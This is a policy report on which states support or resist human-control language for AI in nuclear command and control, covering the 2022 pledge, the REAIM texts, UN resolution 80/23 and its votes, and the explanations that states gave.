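# Which States Support or Resist Human-Control Language on Nuclear Weapons

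## Human control of nuclear weapons and the forums that discuss it

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Since 2022 governments have written versions of it into several international texts, and almost no government disputes it. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted on the principle in resolution 80/23. Six of the nine voted against the resolution and three abstained, according to researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

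States differ on human-control language partly because "human control" can refer to quite different parts of the systems used to operate nuclear weapons, and partly because the forums where they discuss it have different members and different ways of reaching agreement.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and transmit and carry out orders about nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version, which is the best documented, has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call the "always/never" requirement in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*: the president's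 order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

The sequence starts with satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars, which then track the missile. The US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). At this stage, AI pattern recognition could separate ordinary activity from possible attacks faster than older signal processing does.

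The next step is assessment, in which computers calculate where and when each missile will land, and analysts compare the tracks with other intelligence to judge whether the alarm is genuine. AI could merge data from many sensors and help tell real warheads from decoys, and it may already be doing some of this. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, for interpreting large streams of data. The commander did not specify whether those streams include missile warning.

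The assessment then goes to the country's leaders. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, describes a conference in which the president and senior advisers receive the critical information and work out a response. Software already helps staff present the options and their likely consequences. AI could also recommend a course of action, or keep reordering the target list as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues expect warning and decision support to be the main uses of AI in NC3, followed by targeting. They infer much of this from official hints because the details are secret.

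In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, while in India and Pakistan the decision belongs to bodies led by the prime minister. AI could enter at this step only by making the decision in the leader's place, and nearly every government says it rejects that use.

After the decision, staff send an authenticated order, called the emergency action message, over land lines, satellites and radio. Aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations, and very-low-frequency transmitters can reach submerged submarines. Software already composes these messages once a person has decided. In The War Zone's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help*, a US general suggests that AI could also choose the fastest and most secure path for the order.

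The crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers carry out launch orders. At this stage, the possible role of AI is mostly in the weapon and its supporting equipment. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) compares Chinese sources, which discuss AI for missile guidance, with Russian sources, which discuss it for recognising targets.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that militaries have relied on automation and early forms of AI in this field for decades. The US warning system, for example, generates an alert automatically when sensor data cross a preset threshold. The newer concern is machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It is much harder to predict how such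 a program will respond to an input unlike anything in its training data.

### Three things a text can protect

Suppose a satellite detects three bright points of heat over the ocean, which are actually sunlight on high cloud. A program trained mostly on simulated launches labels them as missiles and pairs them with a stray radar echo, so the alert meets the rule requiring detection by two sensors. Twelve minutes before the supposed impact, the president sees a screen showing an attack, a confidence figure of 97% and a recommended reply. No analyst has examined the original image. The president orders a strike, and another program picks the route for sending the order to the submarines.

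If the text in force covers only the decision to use a weapon, humans kept control, because a person made that decision. If it also covers the information used to make the decision, they did not, because no person took part in classifying a cloud as an attack. If it covers the whole NC3 system, the routing program also needs human supervision, even though it worked without error and played no part in the false alarm.

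Governments have used all three approaches, and the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), includes them all. Its preamble quotes the November 2024 affirmation by China and the United States that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also quotes France and Britain, whose policy covers all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That policy can cover steps from the warning to the launch, but only those that count as critical. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly goes further than either and demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems in general, including those that contain AI.

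A promise about the decision alone is easy to make and understand, but it does little for a president who has only a few minutes to decide and is looking at misleading information. Wording about information addresses that problem more directly. Wording about the whole system leaves the fewest gaps but is the hardest to apply. Many of those roughly 250 systems already do some things with no person involved, so a strict reading would rule out equipment that has been in service for years, while a loose reading might require nothing new. RSIS lists how to define human control, and what qualifies as oversight, among the questions that states have yet to answer.

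The worries behind this wording are fairly consistent. One is that a program may produce false output. Examples of nuclear crises are scarce, so it has little relevant data to learn from and may do well in simulations but fail in a real emergency. An adversary might also corrupt the training data, for instance so that the program ignores a certain kind of threat. Another worry is about time. Faster processing could give leaders more minutes to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster answer, and the Arms Control Association warns that the added speed may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. People may also rely too much on a machine's recommendation, especially under pressure, because it can look more objective than a colleague's opinion. On the other side, the Observer Research Foundation argues that better processing could reduce false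 alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. Both sides may be right about different situations. Militaries can measure how often a program raises false alarms by testing it on many ordinary days, but they can't measure its behavior during a real attack in the same way.

### What support means in each setting

States have discussed human control of nuclear weapons mainly in four settings: NPT conferences, the UN General Assembly, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Supporting a text means something different in each.

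The parties to the NPT normally hold a Review Conference every five years and adopt its outcome by consensus, meaning without a vote and with no party objecting. One determined delegation can get a sentence weakened or removed during drafting, because the conference president needs everyone's agreement at the end. Consensus also applies to the document as a whole, so a dispute about one subject can block agreed wording on all the others.

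In May 2026 the president of the NPT Review Conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on an eight-page draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Viet said that more than one section had caused difficulties, but that "a very important reason" was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Viet told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because he had never put the document forward. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. The 2026 conference ended without addressing AI and nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) notes,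 but its collapse is poor evidence of what any government thinks about AI. Even a consensus document can hide disagreement, since a state may accept a sentence it dislikes for the sake of the rest.

The General Assembly provides a much clearer record. Each of the 193 member states has one vote and can support a resolution, oppose it or abstain. The Assembly's committee on disarmament, the First Committee, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice, and delegations often give their reasons in a short statement called an explanation of vote. No state has a veto, so a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of every nuclear-armed state. Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and 22 members did not vote.

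Recorded votes also make it possible to compare states' positions on different resolutions. On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations record does not list Britain and France, which had voted against the nuclear resolution, among the opponents or abstainers. Because a vote normally covers the entire text, a delegation may vote against a resolution over one paragraph, so delegations' explanations of their votes matter nearly as much as the totals.

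The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which have been held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026). Each summit produced a text that governments could choose to endorse. According to the South Korean Foreign Ministry, 61 states supported the Seoul text. In A Coruña, 85 states attended, but only 40 had endorsed the outcome when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared three weeks later. States can also endorse a text late, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 names.

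Governments cannot vote against a text that is put forward for endorsement. A government that objects to it stays off the list, but so do governments that have not got round to endorsing it or are waiting for an unrelated reason. A missing name is therefore weaker evidence of opposition than a recorded vote against. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that several attendees and delegates in A Coruña said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

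The Political Declaration also relies on endorsement, but one government, the United States, launched it and sought supporters. It contains ten measures on the military use of AI. By March 2024 it had 54 endorsers, and they planned three working groups at a meeting that the US State Department hosted that month, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Endorsing it thus involves a state in some continuing work but does not subject it to inspection.

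### Who is missing from which setting

Of the four settings, only the General Assembly has all nine nuclear-armed states as members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so an agreement reached at a Review Conference would not include those four.

REAIM's organisers excluded Russia from the Seoul summit "for the second consecutive time" amid condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024), which means Russia had also been excluded from the summit in The Hague. Russia is not on the list of A Coruña endorsers either. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

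The Political Declaration has the narrowest reach among states with nuclear weapons. Britain and France were among the endorsers the United States announced in November 2023, but China, Russia and North Korea were not, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. The list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) also omits India, Pakistan and Israel.

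States without nuclear weapons can argue for human control in other forums, but they mostly talk to each other there. In early December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, called for human control at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

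### No legal obligation

None of the texts on human control is legally binding. The NPT is binding but has no provision on AI, and the outcome document of a Review Conference is a political commitment that does not amend the treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when the Assembly uses the verb "demands", as it did in resolution 80/23. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration commit their endorsers politically at most. Cortino and Murphy conclude that no legal framework currently obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a human "in the loop", meaning a person with authority over the use of lethal force. A government that broke a political commitment to human control would face criticism from other states if they found out, but they might not, because NC3 systems are among the most secret a state has.

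## The texts from 2022 to 2026 and who supported each

### The 2022 pledge and its copies

Most of the later wording goes back to one sentence in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper from three nuclear-armed states. The United States, Britain and France submitted it to the NPT Review Conference in the summer of 2022. They promised that they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers only their own weapons. Delegations submit working papers under their own names, and the other parties neither vote on them nor agree to them, so the pledge has only three supporters.

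The wording can cover every step from warning to launch. But the pledge doesn't list the critical actions, so each of the three governments decides for itself which steps need a person.

On 16 February 2023 the United States put almost the same sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration, which it issued alone. It changed "we" to "States" and "will" to "should", turning a promise by three governments into a standard for all states. The revised text, which the United States presented for endorsement in November 2023, cut the list of measures from twelve to ten and dropped the nuclear sentence.

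The governments that endorsed the Political Declaration, 54 of them by March 2024, therefore endorsed a document with no clause on nuclear weapons. Some of its general provisions could still apply to NC3, such as those calling for senior officials to oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications" and for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command and control. A government could reasonably conclude that these provisions cover nuclear weapons, but it has not said so by endorsing the text, so it would be a mistake to count the 54 as supporters of human-control language.

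The nuclear sentence appeared again on 10 September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of the REAIM summit in Seoul. Governments called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions as in the 2022 pledge. They added that this was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. That phrase matters to states that do not want a text on safer nuclear weapons to look like acceptance of the weapons.

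"Crucial" is weaker than "will" because it expresses a judgment rather than a promise. The Seoul sentence also leaves out who must maintain the control. Still, 61 states support the Blueprint, far more than support the pledge it copies, and they include the three that wrote that pledge. China attended the summit but, like India and Israel, did not endorse the text. Two months later, the American and Chinese leaders affirmed human control more narrowly, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

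### The general resolutions on military AI

The General Assembly took up military AI in the same period, at first without singling out nuclear weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain. In practice, it mainly led the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report.

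In its successor, resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the report and existing proposals for rules. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the five states that voted against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Three of the five opponents, Burundi, Israel and the United States, had not opposed the 2024 text.

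The text as a whole received 167 votes in favor, slightly more than the year before. Delegations asked for separate votes on 14 of its paragraphs, according to tallies compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). None of the 14 drew more than four votes against in the full Assembly.

States that supported these two resolutions agreed to keep discussing military AI but took no position on who or what should control nuclear weapons. The votes are mainly useful as a baseline for distinguishing governments that object to any UN process on military AI from those that object only when the subject is nuclear.

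### What resolution 80/23 provides

Mexico led the group that proposed a resolution specifically on nuclear weapons. The draft, L.56, dates from 16 October 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of documents for diplomats. The draft became resolution 80/23, which has nine preambular paragraphs that give the background and reasons, and four operative paragraphs that state what the Assembly decided or asked for.

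In the preamble, the UN General Assembly calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and adds that measures to reduce risk are no substitute for disarmament. It is concerned that AI could reduce human control, distort the information that decision-makers receive and shorten the time they have to respond. It is also concerned about AI's built-in technical limits, and warns that malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations" (false output that a program presents as fact) could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

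The preamble also cites existing commitments. It attributes the wording of the 2022 pledge only to France and Britain, although the United States made the pledge with them, and it cites the United States only for the joint affirmation with China. The Assembly urges other states to make similar declarations. It also says that governments should explore how AI could help verify nuclear disarmament.

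The central clause is in paragraph 1, where the Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". "Demands" is the strongest verb in any of the texts. The scope is also the widest, because the paragraph covers whole systems, whether or not they contain AI.

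However, the resolution may require less than the 2022 pledge in one respect. The three governments promised human "involvement" in each critical action, which suggests that a person takes part every time. The Assembly chose "oversight", which an officer can exercise by watching an automated process and stepping in only when something goes wrong. Since the resolution also requires "control" and defines neither word, governments could argue that a person must take part every time or that supervision is enough.

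In paragraph 2, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies and doctrines stating that people will control and oversee any NC3 system containing AI, and that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also put this principle into operation. The Assembly then asks these states to tell relevant forums about their measures and how they carry them out, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

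This is the most practical request in the resolution because outsiders can easily check whether a government has published a policy. Checking whether the government follows that policy would be much harder, and the national security exception lets a state withhold nearly everything about the equipment.

Two phrases in paragraph 2 are open to interpretation. "Nuclear-weapon States", in the NPT's sense, excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which could say that the request is not addressed to them. It is also unclear what it means to "initiate" a decision. For example, automatic alerts from the American warning system start the process in which a president may have to decide whether to launch. The resolution does not settle whether such alerts count, though most governments would probably say that only an order to launch does.

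In **paragraph 3**, the Assembly "stresses the urgent need" for states to develop common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps that keep human control in place. It calls for this work to happen in the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of the parties to relevant treaties, and other multilateral and regional forums. The treaty meetings include NPT conferences, although the paragraph doesn't name the NPT. The paragraph sets no deadline and creates no new body.

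Paragraph 4 placed the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. An agenda item lets states propose a new resolution but does not require them to.

### The votes on resolution 80/23

The First Committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Those voting against in the Assembly were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine nuclear-armed states. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

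The committee vote almost certainly took place on 31 October 2025, though accounts differ on the date. According to a United Nations transcript of 30 October, the chair scheduled the votes on nuclear weapons for the following day. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had reported the adoption by 1 November, in *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 6 November for both AI resolutions, which is too late for the nuclear one. The same article reports 166 committee votes in favour of the general resolution, while Reaching Critical Will reports 163. Neither discrepancy affects the Assembly's totals.

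The United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the draft. Delegations voted separately on two paragraphs before voting on the whole. The Assembly approved the preambular paragraph on the technical limits of AI by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and paragraph 4, on the agenda of the next session, by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. At least two of the nine states that opposed the whole resolution therefore did not vote against the paragraph on technical limits.

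States did not vote separately on paragraph 1, so the UN has no record of any government voting for or against the demand for human control alone. The explanations of vote are the best guide to which parts of the text a government objected to. Australia, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Russia, Switzerland and Zimbabwe each gave one, and France, Britain and the United States gave a joint one.

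The nuclear resolution received less support than two related resolutions that the Assembly adopted the same day. The resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's intervention, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, had a similar result. The nuclear resolution received 49 fewer votes in favor than 80/58, mostly because more states abstained (44, compared with 5). Opposition was only slightly higher, with 9 votes against compared with 5.

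The vote on the nuclear resolution, 80/23, looks much more like the vote on a resolution about the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The TPNW resolution passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Resolution 80/23 received nearly the same number of votes in favour, which suggests that most of its support came from states that usually vote for nuclear disarmament. However, only nine states voted against its text on human control, and a large group abstained. Many of those that abstained probably voted against the TPNW resolution, although the totals cannot prove this.

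### What governments agreed in 2026

The REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026 was the first major occasion after the resolution for governments to repeat or develop the nuclear wording, but the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, does not mention nuclear weapons in any of its 28 paragraphs. It takes note of resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 but not of resolution 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as 80/58.

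Paragraph 12, which covers AI that helps people make decisions, comes closest to a human-control clause. Under it, such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should suit the circumstances. The factors to consider include the system's function and technical characteristics, and its users' training and fatigue. This could be a sensible approach to decision support in NC3, where a tired officer may be too quick to trust a system's output. But the paragraph sets no minimum level of human involvement, and it applies to logistics software as much as to missile warning.

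The document's main verb is also weak, since it "invites" all stakeholders, including companies and universities, to follow its recommendations "as applicable". A few of the recommendations could reduce nuclear risks indirectly, such as the suggestion that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The endorsers also say that they are building on the Seoul Blueprint, which contains the earlier nuclear clause, and want to put its principles into practice. A government could therefore argue that the Seoul clause still stands, but it could not point to any renewed agreement on it.

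The Spanish Foreign Ministry lists 45 endorsers of the newest REAIM text. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them. The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members; the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia are missing. Mexico, which led the effort for a nuclear resolution, is not on the list either.

The NPT Review Conference in the spring of 2026 added nothing to the agreed wording. Its drafts once included a paragraph on AI and nuclear weapons, but that paragraph was removed before the conference collapsed.

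The most recent text comes from the 75 parties to the TPNW, which oppose nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026 they closed their first review conference with a declaration that calls on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control. It warns about the risks of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command and control systems, according to the Associated Press report in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 states that had signed the treaty without ratifying it and 46 observers also took part, for a total of 147 participants. The declaration is the parties' own, so attendance by the others does not show that they support it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

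Mexico, one of those parties, continued its campaign in 2026. Before the conference, Braulio Fausto, one of its disarmament diplomats, spoke about AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum covered by the news agency IPS (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). A month earlier, Foreign Minister Roberto Velasco had described the Mexican initiative to reporters in Madrid (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). Velasco said the initiative aims to ensure that AI never makes the decision when weapons of mass destruction are involved, and that humans always take part in it.

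That description is broader than resolution 80/23 because it includes chemical and biological weapons, but narrower because it covers only the decision to use weapons, not the systems that inform that decision. It could refer to the 2025 resolution or to a new proposal, so it does not show whether Mexico tabled a successor in October or November 2026, or how states voted if it did. The December 2025 roll call remains the strongest evidence of governments' positions.

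### Positions side by side

The table compares the nine nuclear-armed states with eleven others. The UN's published summary lists the states that voted against resolution 80/58 or abstained, so "for or absent" means that a state did neither. For resolution 80/23, it lists only the states that voted against, so "not against" covers a vote in favour, an abstention or an absence.

| State | 2022 pledge | Resolution 80/58, military AI (2025) | Resolution 80/23, AI in NC3 (2025) | A Coruña text (2026) | TPNW declaration (2026) |
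|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Made it | Against | Against | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
| Russia | No | Against | Against | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
| China | No | For or absent | Abstained | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
| France | Made it | For or absent | Against | Endorsed | Boycotted |
| Britain | Made it | For or absent | Against | Endorsed | Boycotted |
| India | No | For or absent | Abstained | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
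| Pakistan | No | For or absent | Abstained | Endorsed | Boycotted |
| Israel | No | Against | Against | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
| North Korea | No | Against | Against | Not endorsed | Boycotted |
| Mexico | No | For or absent | For (lead sponsor) | Not endorsed | Party |
| Austria | No | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed | Party |
| Ireland | No | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed | Party |
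| South Africa | No | For or absent | Not against | Not endorsed | Party |
| Netherlands | No | For (sponsor) | Not against | Endorsed | Not a party |
| South Korea | No | For (sponsor) | Not against | Endorsed | Not a party |
| Germany | No | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed | Not a party |
| Japan | No | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed | Not a party |
| Australia | No | For or absent | Not against | Endorsed | Not a party |
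| Argentina | No | Abstained | Against | Not endorsed | Not a party |
| Iran | No | Abstained | Not against | Not endorsed | Not a party |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear resolution, 80/23, and the three that made the 2022 pledge voted against it. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions, whereas France and Britain opposed only the nuclear one. China, India and Pakistan opposed neither, and Pakistan also endorsed the A Coruña text. So did the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Australia, which are American allies without nuclear weapons. None of these allies voted against resolution 80/23, and Argentina was the only state without nuclear weapons in the table that did. Mexico and South Africa are parties to the TPNW but did not endorse the A Coruña text, while Austria and Ireland are parties and also endorsed it.

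## The United States, Britain and France: a shared pledge and a joint vote against

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France became the first nuclear-armed states to promise together that people would stay in control of their nuclear weapons, then encouraged other governments to do the same. On 31 October 2025 they voted against a draft resolution that demanded such control from every state with nuclear weapons. The one reason they gave was that the draft said too little about the benefits of AI. This complaint has some basis in the text, but it does not explain why they opposed the draft instead of abstaining, because two governments with much the same complaint voted for it.

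### The origin of the pledge

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the US Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This wording covers only the final authorisation to use the weapons.

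Shortly before the joint commitment, Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. It also strongly encouraged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments.

The joint pledge on human control followed within weeks, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States dated 29 July. The pledge is one of nine measures the paper lists for reducing nuclear risk. Others include giving leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis and keeping weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents. The paper does not mention AI, and the three governments called human control "long-standing policy".

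The three countries also used the paper to set themselves apart from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine five months earlier. They condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" in the paper. In a ministerial statement published by the UK government, they called on Russia to stop its nuclear rhetoric and presented the paper as an account of responsible practice.

The three introduced their list in 2022 as measures that the Review Conference "could endorse". So three years before their joint vote against in 2025, they were willing to have the NPT's other parties, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, adopt the principle of human control in a common document.

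### Three national versions

The United States restated the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The phrase is less precise than it sounds. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association cites, is about weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets, so it is hard to apply to a program that only sorts satellite data.

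Congress wrote its own version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. This version protects the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. The principle does not cover the information those decisions are based on.

France has mostly relied on the joint text. In its national report to the NPT parties, it cited the 2022 commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

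These versions differ in what they would require. The Arms Control Association describes a possible future system in which algorithms devise a menu of responses to an attack and the president picks one. A British prime minister who picked from such a menu would satisfy the British sentence of June 2022, because a politician would have made the choice. Under the joint pledge, a person would also have to help draw up the menu if that counts as critical to "informing" the decision. None of the three governments has said whether it does. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, indicates that other states have not clarified this either.

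### Asking others to match it

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, told reporters that the United States would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. GZERO describes the commitment as keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons out of the reach of autonomous AI, which is narrower than the 2022 pledge. China accepted similar wording in November 2024, while Russia made no comparable statement until 2026.

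All three governments endorsed the Seoul text in September 2024, which was easy because it required nothing beyond what they had already promised. But a group made up mostly of states without nuclear weapons had now adopted the wording, and the three did not object to this.

As of early 2025, not all five nuclear-weapon states had yet explicitly declared that humans should have the final say in nuclear decisions, according to the European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank in London.

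In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly makes much the same request as the American call, and only of nuclear-weapon states that have not yet declared such a policy. The United States, Britain and France could reasonably claim that they had. Australia's delegate similarly said before the vote that the draft supported the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States.

### The vote and the joint explanation

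Mexico had been consulting other delegations since July 2025. When it presented the draft on 30 October, its delegate said the text would cost the UN nothing and proposed no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The UN General Assembly record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the original sponsors. All six are parties to the TPNW, which the United States, Britain and France reject. The draft does not mention that treaty.

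After the vote, France read a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of it is about other drafts, with three sentences near the end on the AI draft. In those sentences, the governments say that they could not support the draft and that it does not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications", and they repeat the 2022 pledge. On 3 November, the American delegate referred colleagues to this statement and gave no further reason for the vote on the AI draft.

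The statement does not specify any benefits or what they would be for. RSIS reads the objection as referring to AI's benefits for NC3 systems. That is the natural reading given the draft's subject, but the wording could also cover benefits in other areas, some of which the draft mentioned.

### How well the benefits argument holds up

The opportunities listed in the resolution's preamble all concern disarmament. The UN General Assembly mentions verification, transparency and accountability, and adds that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help to reduce risk "in support of nuclear disarmament".

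*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states' views, identifies better situational awareness, earlier warning and support for decision-makers as the attractions of AI for these states. The resolution mentions none of these benefits, while two paragraphs of its preamble describe dangers. If the three governments meant military benefits within NC3, their description of the text is accurate.

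The three states could also have made a serious argument about safety, but did not. If machine learning turned out to recognise false alarms better than current software does, a UN text that describes AI in NC3 only as a danger might discourage a government from installing the safer system. This would not have been a strong reason to reject the resolution's demand for human control, which expressly covers systems that contain AI. The Assembly therefore assumed that states might use it. A government can believe that AI improves early warning and still agree that people should oversee it. The 2022 pledge does not mention the benefits of AI either, and the three did not seem to find it unbalanced.

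Mexico had also changed the draft to attract more support. Switzerland praised it for "better focusing and balancing the text", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. Egypt, which wanted a stronger resolution, complained that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Neither delegation said which passages had changed. The first version may have been so unacceptable to the three states that the revisions made little difference, but then they would probably have mentioned in their explanation what was still wrong besides the missing benefits.

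Other governments' votes are the best test, because several of them shared the complaint:

| State | What it said about AI's benefits | Vote in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Welcomed the paragraph on opportunities but wanted more balance | For |
| Switzerland | Wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war | For |
| Japan | Saw a need to balance risks and opportunities | Abstained |
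| United States, Britain and France | Said the draft did not sufficiently reflect the benefits | Against |

Japan also said that it highly valued Mexico's revisions and wanted to continue the discussion. None of the first three states has nuclear weapons, so the resolution would not have affected their own command systems, which may have made it easier for them to overlook an unbalanced preamble. But China, which does have such systems, abstained. The United States, Britain and France could have registered the same complaint by abstaining.

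The three states might also have criticised the draft's account of the risks in more detail. In committee, only 94 states supported the paragraph on AI's technical limits, 21 fewer than supported the draft as a whole, according to Reaching Critical Will. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph. Its delegate argued that the wording seemed to confuse general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might exaggerate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. The joint explanation contains no comparably specific objections that a drafter could act on.

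### What the other AI resolution adds

Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on resolution 80/58, which covers military AI in general. The Assembly calls in it for efforts to address both the "opportunities and challenges" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reports. This fits the benefits argument, because both governments accepted a more balanced text. But resolution 80/58 also contains no demand about nuclear weapons, so their votes would also fit an objection to the nuclear subject itself.

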